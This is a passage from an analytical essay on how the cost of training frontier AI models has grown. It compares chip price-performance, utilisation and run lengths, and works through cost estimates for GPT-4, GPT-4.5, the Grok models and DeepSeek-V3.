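The table compares the speed and price of successive Nvidia data-centre chips, with speed measured in the fastest number format commonly used for training at the time. The first four rows use speeds and prices collected by Cottier and colleagues. The H100 price of $30,000 is Epoch AI's figure for 2023.

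| Chip | Released | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Price | Billion FLOP per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | 8 (32-bit) | $5,000 | 1.6 |
| P100 | June 2016 | 19 (16-bit) | $5,699 | 3.3 |
| V100 | March 2018 | 125 (16-bit, tensor cores) | $11,458 | 10.9 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 (16-bit, tensor cores) | $15,000 | 20.8 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 990 (16-bit, tensor cores) | $30,000 | 33.0 |

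Speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.6 a year from the K80 to the A100, and by a factor of 1.5 a year from the K80 to the H100. The largest jump came with the first tensor cores, when speed per dollar more than tripled in 21 months.

At 32 bits, the H100 performs about 66 trillion FLOP per second, or 2.2 billion per dollar. That is only 1.4 times as much per dollar as the K80 offered almost eight years earlier. The new formats and tensor cores therefore account for a factor of about 15 in this series' 21-fold gain. The 0.14 trend is steeper partly because its sample includes gaming cards, which offer more 32-bit speed per dollar than data-centre chips.

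A longer series shows a less extreme result. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that speed doubled every 1.67 years at 32 bits and every 1.43 years at 16 bits, while release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Speed per dollar therefore grew 1.3 times a year at 32 bits and 1.4 times a year at 16 bits. The 32-bit gain nearly disappears in the table because prices rose faster from the K80 to the H100, doubling about every three years. In both series, progress within a single format is too slow to explain why a dollar buys 1.7 to 2.1 times as much compute each year.

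### Utilisation, data-centre chips and TPUs

Developers have also got better at keeping their chips busy. Epoch AI finds that utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.0 to 1.2. The trend is uncertain because only 22 models have usable estimates, but at that rate a developer would go from 20 percent utilisation to 43 percent in eight years. These gains are limited, since a chip can't exceed its peak speed.

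Multiplying the 1.1 by the 1.5 to 1.6 for chips in the number formats used for training gives 1.6 to 1.8 times more useful computation per dollar each year. That explains the whole gap between compute growth and cost growth if compute grew 4 times a year, but leaves a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 a year unexplained if it grew 5 times.

The move from gaming cards to data-centre chips doesn't directly explain why costs have grown more slowly than compute, because Nvidia charges more for the same basic speed in a data-centre chip. The extra money buys fast connections between chips. The H100's own link carries 7 times as much data as the standard connection in a server, according to Epoch AI. Large training runs would waste much of their chips' speed without such links, so the benefit of data-centre chips appears mainly in utilisation, and listing it as a separate cause would count it twice.

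Google's TPUs may have slowed cost growth, but estimates of their speed per dollar can't confirm it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the fourth generation gave Google about 2.6 times as much speed per dollar as an A100. That advantage lowers the level of costs, but its effect on growth depends on how it changes over time. From the first generation to the fourth, the estimated speed per dollar rose about sixfold in roughly six years, or 1.35 times a year. This almost exactly matches the 0.14 OOM trend because the study used that trend to estimate what older TPUs cost, so the estimates aren't independent evidence of faster progress. TPUs could still have slowed cost growth if more of the later models used them, or if the estimates miss a growing advantage.

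Without the TPU-trained models, cost grew 3.0 times a year. The compute growth figure of 4 to 5 times a year still includes those models, so dividing it by 3.0 is unsound. The result, 1.3 to 1.7, would nearly close the gap with 32-bit price-performance.

### Do the two growth rates cover the same models?

The growth rates for cost and compute cover different models and years, and this probably matters more to the gap between them than any single chip improvement still missing from the account. The cost series covers top-ten models from October 2015 to the end of 2023. Epoch AI's figure of 4 to 5 times a year for compute summarizes several trends, some of which go back to 2010 and all of which run into 2024. The choice of models also affects the rate. For top-ten models since 2018, compute grew 4.2 times a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3 times with them.

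The cost series includes AlphaGo Zero. Dividing compute growth of 3.3 times a year by cost growth of 2.4 times a year gives 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year. That matches the 32-bit rate and would remove the discrepancy, but this comparison is also flawed because the two figures cover different periods. The 3.3 figure starts in 2018, while the cost series includes the previous two years, when compute was growing faster.

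Epoch AI has also changed its compute figure for AlphaGo Zero. Its later list of model training times gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 500 times less than the figure behind its 2023 cost estimate. Self-play used about 500 times as much computation as learning, so the later figure probably leaves self-play out. A compute trend fitted to the newer data would lack this early outlier, while the published cost trend still includes it, so compute would seem to have grown faster relative to cost than it did.

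Comparing compute and cost for the same models is a better test. The next table does this for seven models, using compute from Epoch's list and costs based on cloud prices from Stanford's AI Index.

| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Cloud-price cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | $930 | 0.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $4.3 million | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
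| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | $6.4 million | 13 × 10¹⁶ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $12.4 million | 20 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $78 million | 27 × 10¹⁶ |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | $3.9 million | 21 × 10¹⁶ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $191 million | 26 × 10¹⁶ |

A line through all seven points rises by a factor of 1.7 a year, or 1.4 without the Transformer. Google trained the Transformer on P100s, the last of these chips without tensor cores, so only the early part of the series includes the one-off jump from tensor cores.

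Seven models are too few to determine the rate, and rental prices depend partly on how much profit cloud companies take. Still, 1.7 is within the 1.6 to 1.8 range that better chips and better utilisation can explain. The 2.1 figure most likely comes from dividing two growth rates that describe different sets of models, so there may be no large unexplained improvement.

### Chip prices since 2023

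Epoch AI now measures performance per dollar by dividing the total computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.36 to 1.66.

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar improved by only 6 percent a year, because buyers spent mostly on the H100 and closely related chips. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which made up 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79 percent a year later. The first Blackwell chip, the GB200, gives about 1.8 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the newer GB300 about 2.3 times.

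The new measure is similar to the old 32-bit one because it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast with numbers half as long gets the same score. The 1.49 figure therefore excludes speed gained by using shorter numbers, which mattered so much between the K80 and the V100.

Dividing compute growth of 5 times a year by the average yearly gain in performance per dollar, 1.49 times, gives 3.4, close to Epoch AI's cost rate of 3.5. But that gain was 6 percent a year at first, and later performance per dollar doubled each year. If compute grew steadily at 5 times a year, costs should have grown about 4.7 times a year in the first period and about 2.5 times a year in the second. The change would affect training runs later than chip sales, because developers have to install the chips first.

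The calculation also leaves out number formats and utilisation, which together could lower the answer considerably. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large computing systems from 2019 to 2025. The leading company-owned machines became 2.7 times faster each year in 16-bit arithmetic, and 3.0 times faster in the fastest format each machine offers. Newer formats therefore contributed a factor of up to 1.1 a year, if developers used them. With that and another factor of 1.1 for utilisation, compute growth of 5 times a year implies cost growth of about 2.8 times, roughly midway between 2.4 and 3.4.

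Cheaper chips from companies other than Nvidia may become more important. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e gives almost 6 times the H100's performance per dollar, based on what Google pays to have it made. This overstates the TPU's advantage because it compares a production cost with Nvidia's selling price. Google and Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs to other companies, which will pay a margin that Google avoids.

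### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Compute can grow because a developer uses more chips, runs them for longer or gets more out of each one. For the top-ten models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates the yearly growth of each:

| Component | Growth per year (80 percent interval) | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times (1.50–1.91) | About 40 percent |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times (1.37–1.71) | About 33 percent |
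| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 times (1.36–1.48) | About 27 percent |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, less than the 4.17 times a year that Epoch measures for compute directly. The figures differ because different models are missing different data, so each rate is based on a different set of models. Among models with data on all three factors, the product grows 4.27 times a year.

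Training cost rises in direct proportion to the number of chips and the number of days they run. Together, these increased chip-hours by a factor of 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6 a year. Faster chips raise the cost only to the extent that each one is more expensive. Total cost grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, slightly less than chip-hours, so the cost of a chip-hour can't have risen much on average across these models, even as chips became faster. This is a rough check, because the two growth rates cover periods that differ by a few years.

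Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 shows how these factors combine. The GPT-4 column uses the inferred hardware of 26,000 A100s running for 90 days. Epoch lists training times of 95 days for GPT-4 and 15 days for GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9,700 V100s | 26,000 A100s | 2.7 |
| Days | 15 | 90 | 6 |
| Useful speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | 25 | 104 | 4.2 |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
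| Installed price per chip | $23,800 | $30,600 | 1.3 |
| **Wear on the hardware** | $1.7 million | $36 million | 21 |

Compute rose 67-fold and hardware cost 21-fold, so a dollar bought 3.2 times as much computation. The A100's higher peak speed contributed a factor of 2.5, and the rise in utilisation from 20 to 33 percent contributed a factor of 1.7. The A100's higher price reduced the gain by a factor of 1.3. Over the 2.8 years between the two releases, computation per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year. Both chips have tensor cores, so the jump from 32-bit arithmetic did not contribute to the gain.

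The longer training run was the largest single reason for GPT-4's extra compute, and that increase is hard to repeat. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year for all notable models since 2010, and by 1.4 a year for the five largest language models at any time since 2020. Increases in run length seem to have paused for the very largest models. GPT-4 trained for 95 days, and later runs lasted 100 days for Gemini Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025.

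There is also an economic limit on how long a training run can usefully last. If a run takes too long, a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms can still finish ahead. Epoch estimates that the limit is about 9 months, with a range of 6 to 14, and that the largest runs would reach it around 2027 if they kept lengthening at their past rate.

If training runs stop getting longer, developers can keep compute growing by using more chips. The amortized cost would hardly change, because two thousand chips lose about as much value in one month as one thousand do in two, but the acquisition cost would double. A limit on run length would therefore make acquisition costs grow faster even if the amortized cost of each run stayed on trend.

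### Why supercomputer costs grew only 1.9 times a year

Pilz and colleagues find that the hardware cost of the ten leading AI supercomputers at any time grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 (90 percent interval: 1.8 to 2.1). The number of chips per machine grew 1.6-fold a year, so the cost per chip rose about 1.2-fold a year. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, which implies that performance per dollar in that format grew 1.3-fold a year, in line with the other fixed-format estimates.

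Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.4 for training cost. The paper gives two reasons for the difference. One is that training runs got 1.4 times longer each year, so each run used up more of the same machine's value. This is slightly more than enough to explain the gap on its own, because 1.9 × 1.4 is 2.7, and an increase in length of 1.26 times a year would have closed it.

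Staff costs, the other reason given, do not explain why costs have grown more slowly than compute, because the estimate of 2.4x per year covers only hardware and energy. Including staff would probably not have made costs grow much faster, since Cottier and colleagues found that the staff share of development costs hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The 1.9 figure is the growth of a purchase price, so it should also be compared with the purchase price of the hardware behind frontier models. Cottier and colleagues found that this price grew 2.5 times a year. Neither longer training runs nor staff costs can explain the gap, since neither affects what a machine costs to buy.

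Differences between the samples are a more likely reason. Pilz and colleagues track the largest machines, including government systems that never trained a frontier model. Government machines such as Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, dominated the early years of the series. Later, the performance of leading public systems grew only 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for company systems. If cost kept pace with performance, the cost in a series limited to companies would have grown about 2.1 times a year.

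Training runs may also have taken up a growing share of available machines. The computing speed the largest runs needed grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the speed of the leading company-owned machines grew by a factor of 3.0, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The two studies also cover different years, and the supercomputer dataset includes only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

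## What have the largest training runs since 2024 cost?

Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, had the most expensive training run with a detailed public cost estimate. Epoch AI puts the cost at $490 million, about twelve times the amortized estimate for GPT-4. Few other models released since the start of 2024 have cost estimates. Most of those estimates also come from Epoch AI, so one mistaken assumption could affect the whole series.

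### The models of 2024

No 2024 model in the charts of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* cost more to train, at cloud prices, than Google's Gemini Ultra of December 2023, estimated at $192 million. The most expensive 2024 model listed is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million, followed by xAI's Grok-2 at $107 million and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, at $41 million. But the charts include no 2024 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because developers had become more secretive about how they trained their models.

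The $170 million estimate for Llama 3.1 comes from a high rental price. The run lasted 89 days, and Stanford HAI lists its power draw as 25.3 megawatts. Under Epoch AI's power assumptions for Grok 4, an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.7 kilowatts at peak, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If Meta used H100s, it ran about 15,000 of them for a total of 32 million chip-hours. The estimate then works out to about $5.40 per chip-hour, while the general market price was about $2. At $2, the run would have cost $63 million.

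The Grok 4 estimate uses an hourly price of about $2, which is lower than the price used for Llama 3.1. Grok 4 cost three times as much as Llama 3.1 on the published figures, but nearly eight times as much if both are calculated at the same hourly price.

OpenAI's main release of 2024, GPT-4o, probably cost less to train than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s at 35 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that much compute would cost between $16 million and $80 million, compared with $79 million for GPT-4 at cloud prices.

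### GPT-4.5

OpenAI spent far more on GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. The figure that people usually attribute to Epoch AI is about $400 million, and it agrees with the inputs that Epoch AI published:

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days | 122 days |
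| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

*63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million*

The estimate ranges from $130 million, using the low values for all three inputs, to $1.2 billion, using the high values, but the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, there is an 80 percent chance that the cost was between about $200 million and $750 million.

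OpenAI disclosed none of these inputs. Epoch AI based its chip count on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another outside estimate. It thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The cloud price is at least the right kind to use here, since OpenAI rented its computers.

For GPT-4.5, $400 million is a better estimate than the $200 million used in a worked example in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The lower figure is probably a round number chosen for the example. According to a note to the example, GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, estimated at around $500 million.

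### Grok 3

xAI released Grok 3 in the same month as GPT-4.5, without publishing a cost. Tom's Hardware suggested that it could have been $1 billion or more, and mentioned a claim that Grok 3 used ten times as many GPUs as Grok-2. Ten times Grok-2's $107 million is indeed about $1 billion, but this would assume that both runs lasted equally long and paid the same price per chip-hour.

Carbon emissions give a better estimate for Grok 3. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 59,200 tons of CO₂ for training Grok 3 and 72,816 tons for Grok 4. If the two calculations assume the same emissions per chip-hour, Grok 3 used 81 percent as many chip-hours as Grok 4. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at 246 million chip-hours, which implies almost exactly 200 million for Grok 3. Such a round number suggests that Stanford HAI started from 200 million and 246 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, training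 Grok 3 would have cost about $400 million.

The result is plausible for a 90-day run, because 200 million chip-hours in that time would take about 93,000 H100s. These would draw nearly 160 megawatts at peak, and Stanford HAI reports that Grok 3 drew more than 100 megawatts. This comparison does not confirm the number of chip-hours, which still has to come from xAI.

### The Grok 4 calculation

xAI did not say how many chip-hours Grok 4 took. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up for the next model. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the resulting figure, 246 million H100-hours, is very uncertain.

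Epoch AI then priced those hours in two ways. The first uses rental prices, with a 90 percent range of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. At $2.04, the middle of this range, the hours would cost $503 million, slightly more than Epoch's median estimate of $490 million.

The second method prices the run as if xAI owned the chips. Epoch estimated how long a chip keeps its value from the rate at which hardware improves, charged the run for its share of that time, and added electricity. The electricity estimate takes several steps:

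1. An H100 draws up to 700 watts.
2. Multiplying by 2.03 covers the other equipment, such as network switches, and multiplying by 1.2 covers cooling and power conversion. That makes 1.7 kilowatts.
3. Average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, or 1.28 kilowatts.
4. Over 246 million hours, this comes to about 310 gigawatt-hours.

At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost between $25 million and $62 million, with a central estimate of $39 million. Subtracting that estimate from Epoch's total of $490 million leaves about $450 million for the hardware.

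| | Rental method | Depreciation method |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
| Hardware per chip-hour | Included in rent | $1.83 |
| Electricity per chip-hour | Included in rent | $0.16 |
| Total per chip-hour | $1.99 | $1.99 |
| Cost of the run | $490 million | $490 million |

Both totals use the same figure of 246 million H100-hours, so their match shows only that the two ways of pricing an H100-hour agree. If the true number were 123 million, both would give $245 million. An independent check would need other evidence about the size of the run, such as electricity bills or a disclosure from xAI.

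Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 seems high for the number of chip-hours. In September 2026, Epoch listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. H100s running at full 16-bit speed could perform 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million hours, so xAI would have needed a high utilisation of 57 percent. At 35 percent, the same compute would take 400 million chip-hours and cost $800 million. xAI may have reached the higher speed by using 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run, or the compute estimate may be too high. This discrepancy suggests that the narrow range of rental prices reflects only a small part of the uncertainty in the cost.

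### The series after Gemini Ultra

| Model | Released | Estimated cost | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $41 million | Cloud price, Stanford HAI | Moderate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $170 million | Cloud price, Stanford HAI | Good for the chip-hours, but the price is high |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | $107 million | Cloud price, Stanford HAI | Moderate |
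| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $390 million | Cloud price, from inputs by Epoch AI | Low, about $200–750 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | $400 million | Inferred chip-hours at $2 | Low |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | Cloud price and depreciation, Epoch AI | Low, because the chip-hours are inferred |

The confidence ratings are judgements, since the sources do not rate the cost estimates on a common scale.

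Epoch's data also has amortized cost estimates for models missing from the table, including Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Behemoth, according to a list that Our World in Data updated in May 2026. Of these five, only Behemoth, a very large model that Meta presented as a preview, is likely to change the overall picture. Its training drew more than 100 megawatts, according to Stanford HAI, so it may have cost as much as Grok 3 if the run lasted as long.

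### Did costs stay on trend after GPT-4?

Training costs rose from $40 million for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to $490 million for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is growth of 2.9 times a year. The table shows what Grok 4 would be expected to cost if costs had grown from GPT-4's at each of the commonly quoted rates.

| Growth per year | Expected cost in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | $120 million |
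| 2.4 times | $310 million |
| 3.5 times | $740 million |

The $490 million estimate is about 60% above the cost implied by growth of 2.4 times a year and a third below the cost implied by 3.5 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, it is almost exactly halfway between them, so the comparison can't show which of the two rates is right. It does count against a rate of 1.6 times a year for the largest runs, because that rate could hold between these two models only if the estimated ratio of their costs were four times too high.

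Adjusting for inflation changes the growth rate only slightly. The GPT-4 figure is in 2023 dollars, and the Grok 4 figure uses prices from around 2025. If inflation is 3 percent a year, $490 million in 2025 is about $460 million in 2023 dollars, and the growth rate falls from 2.93 to 2.86 times a year.

The way each estimate treats the chips' value matters more. Cottier and colleagues, who estimated GPT-4's $40 million, date every GPU from 90 days after its release, even if the developer bought it later. Applying their method to Grok 4 gives a much lower cost:

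1. An H100 at $30,000 costs about $60,500 with its share of the server and network.
2. On 100,000 chips, the run would take 102 days. Counting back from July 2025, with the study's standard 60 days between the end of training and release, puts the start in late January.
3. The method treats the chips as 2.1 years old by then and worth 51 percent of their original price, or $30,800.
4. At a loss of 32.2 percent a year, each chip-hour uses up $1.13 of hardware value. The whole run uses up $278 million.
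5. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $25 million.

The total is about $300 million, close to the $310 million expected at 2.4 times a year. The inputs are too rough to support so close a match, but it shows that the apparent speed-up to 2.9 times a year may come entirely from a change of method. If xAI bought its H100s well after their release at close to the original price, Epoch's $490 million is nearer to what xAI spent. That figure is still not comparable with GPT-4's $40 million, because the GPT-4 estimate discounts the price of the chips more steeply.

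Growth rates calculated from cloud prices vary even more. The $79 million figure for GPT-4 is based on listed prices for a three-year commitment, and the $170 million figure for Llama 3.1 is based on a much higher price than Epoch used for Grok 4.

| Comparison | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost, as published | $40 million | $490 million | 2.9 times |
| Amortized cost, with Cottier and colleagues' method for both | $40 million | $300 million | 2.4 times |
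| Cloud price, Grok 4 at about $2 per chip-hour | $79 million | $490 million | 2.2 times |
| Cloud price, Grok 4 at $5.40 per chip-hour | $79 million | $1.33 billion | 3.4 times |

All four rows use the same estimate of Grok 4's chip-hours. If the true figure is half that, the growth rate in the first row falls to 2.2 times a year, and if it is double, the rate rises to 3.9. The second row is the fairest comparison with the original trend, and it is consistent with growth of 2.4 times a year. But two models are too few to establish a trend, since the costs of the models used to fit the original one typically differed from it by a factor of up to five.

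The cost record in Epoch's database is no better a test. Poleg charts a tenfold rise since GPT-4, which works out to 2.0 times a year only if the period runs to July 2026. If the record dates from February 2025, when both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 came out, it grew 3.3 times a year up to then. It may have stayed flat since only because nobody has estimated the cost of more expensive models.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

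Each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are unknown.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the pattern would have required 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. That would have cost about $1.6 billion on H100s at 35 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

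OpenAI didn't need such a run mainly because post-training changed. In this step, which follows pre-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Until 2024, it typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to improve models much more in this step by using reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

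Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer using them could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. These figures are illustrative, and the $22 million total is not an estimate of GPT-5's cost. Epoch says the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark.

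The new techniques allowed a smaller run to beat GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply them to a model of GPT-4.5's size because it lacked time. Large-scale reinforcement learning needs suitable problems and many experiments, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this "a big disaster".

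A smaller model is also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users, which may have influenced the decision. Epoch is unsure how much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to train a smaller one.

The argument that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's is convincing, but it is an inference from OpenAI's circumstances and is little help in estimating how much less. Total development may well have taken more compute for GPT-5, because OpenAI's research budget was growing quickly.

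GPT-5 was part of a wider shift. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's compute would cost about $100 million on H100s, under the same assumptions as before. The largest runs, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not always produce the best models. The trend in the cost of the most expensive runs therefore tracks the cost of building a leading model less closely than it did in 2023.

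### What counts as one run?

Reinforcement learning also makes the final run harder to define and its cost harder to estimate. Before 2024, leaving everything except pre-training out of a cost estimate caused an error of about 1 percent. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers have been able to increase the compute used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months.

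An operation in reinforcement learning costs more than one in pre-training, because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts at problems, and chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 percent. A cost estimate that applies one utilisation rate to the whole run will therefore be too low for models with a lot of reinforcement learning.

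Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI made its o-series models, which include o1 and o3, by further training GPT-4o and its smaller version, using between 1 and 30 percent of the base model's compute. If GPT-4o took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the middle of Epoch's range, and cost $36 million at 35 percent utilisation, another 30 percent of that compute would cost $11 million at the same utilisation. At 10 percent utilisation, it would cost $38 million, slightly more than the base model.

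In this example, o3 cost $38 million, or $74 million if its base model, GPT-4o, is included. An estimate of a company's total spending should count GPT-4o only once, as Denain and Wu do when a developer releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version. The $74 million figure is more useful for estimating what it would cost to make o3 from scratch.

The figure for Grok 4 could also change by a factor of five, depending on whether it includes earlier training. The estimates imply that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, 46 million more than Grok 3. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's base model and the 246 million hours include that earlier work, the new training took at least 46 million hours, or about $92 million at $2 an hour. Adding the $400 million for Grok 3 to the $490 million for Grok 4 would then count most of Grok 3's computation twice.

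A developer can use a large model to generate synthetic training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one. The usual definition excludes it, so a company can make a model's final training run look cheaper by moving the expensive work into an earlier model.

### The models of 2026

No cost estimate appears to exist for the final training run of any 2026 flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI has not published a training cost for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the two models at the top of its capabilities index in November 2026.

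Stanford HAI's yearly cost figures have also stopped. The research and development chapter of its 2026 report has no section on training costs, although it still covers compute, power and emissions. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or run length for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders previously calculated costs from these details.

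When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method has become less reliable because newer models can perform better with less training compute. GPT-5, for example, beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks, probably with a smaller training run. A cost estimate based on a 2026 model's performance could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

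Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing doesn't disclose how much of its computing spending went to training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the filing to estimate that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of that, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in those six months. That would cover every model Anthropic trained, and the share at Anthropic could be quite different.

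In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would learn to apply reinforcement learning at a larger scale and was adding many more chips. At least some 2026 models likely use more compute than GPT-4.5, and a billion-dollar training run may already have taken place. But Grok 4 remains the latest large model with a usable cost estimate, so the trend can be tested only up to July 2025.

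## Do cheaply trained models such as DeepSeek-V3 break the trend?

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a leading language model, DeepSeek-V3, for $5.576 million. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, whose final training run probably cost about 70 times as much. DeepSeek's releases that winter led investors worldwide to sell technology stocks, according to CTV News, because cheap models seemed to threaten companies such as Nvidia.

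DeepSeek-V3 doesn't break the trend, because the trend follows the largest training runs and V3's was small. It does show how fast the cost of a given level of performance can fall.

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

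| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure prices the final run at cloud rental rates. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report calls the machines "our cluster", so DeepSeek may not have rented them by the hour. If an H800 cost as much as an H100, buying the cluster, including its servers and network, would have cost about $124 million.

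The report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out some of the computation used to produce the post-training data. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distillation, training it on the output of a model from its R1 series. The 5,000 GPU hours of post-training are far too few to include training that model.

SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, says that treating the $6 million as V3's full cost is like quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the product. It estimates that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, but that figure covers all of the company's work, not just V3. If V3's development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, the range that Cottier and colleagues use, the computing cost was between $7 million and $22 million.

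### Are the chip-hours believable?

Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, but the chip-hours fit the size of the model. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

*3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 2.664 million chip-hours ≈ 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip*

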